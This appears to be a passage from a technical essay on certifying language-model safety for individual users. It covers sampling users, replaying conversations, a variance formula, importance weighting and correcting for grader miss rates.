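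Liu and colleagues call choosing $\alpha$ "challenging" because no single value is likely to suit every application and user. Their method makes $\alpha$ easy to change but doesn't determine what it should be. Setting $\alpha$ to 5% makes the method focus on the worst 5% of the model's answers to each prompt, regardless of what share of users send that prompt, so $\alpha$ is not a minimum subgroup mass. A company that lets users adjust $\alpha$ would also have to certify the model at the settings they choose.

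### From queries to users

Deployment simulation comes closest to providing the data for a user-level guarantee, but it would need a different sample. Williams and colleagues draw messages at random, which gives heavy users more weight, and remove account identifiers, so they cannot average over each user's messages. A company could replace each identifier with a random code, draw users with equal probability, and then sample several of each user's conversations. It would have to protect these linked records more carefully, because several conversations reveal more about a person than one does.

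The company could then replay each conversation with the new model several times. Suppose it replays $m$ independently drawn conversations from a user and samples $k$ answers to each. The variance of that user's estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p(x))}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{mk},$$

where the variance and expectation are over that user's conversations. Sampling more answers, or using importance sampling, reduces only the second term. In the earlier example of users who all have a true failure rate of 2%, sorting them by ten conversations each made the worst tenth appear to fail 11.7% of the time. If every query has a 2% risk, enough repeated answers bring this figure down to 2%. If 2% of queries always fail and the others never do, the figure stays at 11.7% however many answers the company samples, and only more conversations per user will help. The large effect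 of paraphrasing suggests that risk can vary a lot between one user's queries, so the company should measure this variation before deciding how to spend its budget.

With 1.3 million conversations, as in OpenAI's study, the company could replay ten from each of 130,000 users. With the fixed-threshold margin from earlier, sampling error would add about 2 percentage points to the bound for the worst tenth of users and 7 points for the worst hundredth. The amount of data is therefore manageable for groups of this size, although the bound would still include some chance variation within each user's record.

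For rarer and more serious failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the contexts where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the distortion. Applied to users, the company could screen for the 1% who seem most at risk and draw half the sample from them. The sample of 130,000 would then contain 65,000 high-risk users instead of 1,300. To correct for this, each of these users would have a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and each of the others a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. The company would still need the other half of the sample because the screening will miss some people at risk.

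People can check a sample of replies to estimate what share of failures the automatic grader misses. If the grader misses at most a share $m$ of the failures in every group the certificate covers, dividing the bound by $1-m$ corrects for the missed failures. With $m = 20\%$, a bound of 11% becomes 13.75%. An average miss rate is not enough for this correction, because the grader may miss more failures in a dialect it handles poorly.

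Replaying a conversation regenerates only the next reply, so the company would still have to release the model to a random sample of users and grade their whole conversations. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but their graders judged only the last reply, not harm that builds up over a conversation. The company should also repeat the measurement while the model is in use. In the median category, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, possibly because OpenAI changed the system prompt and other settings during the deployment.
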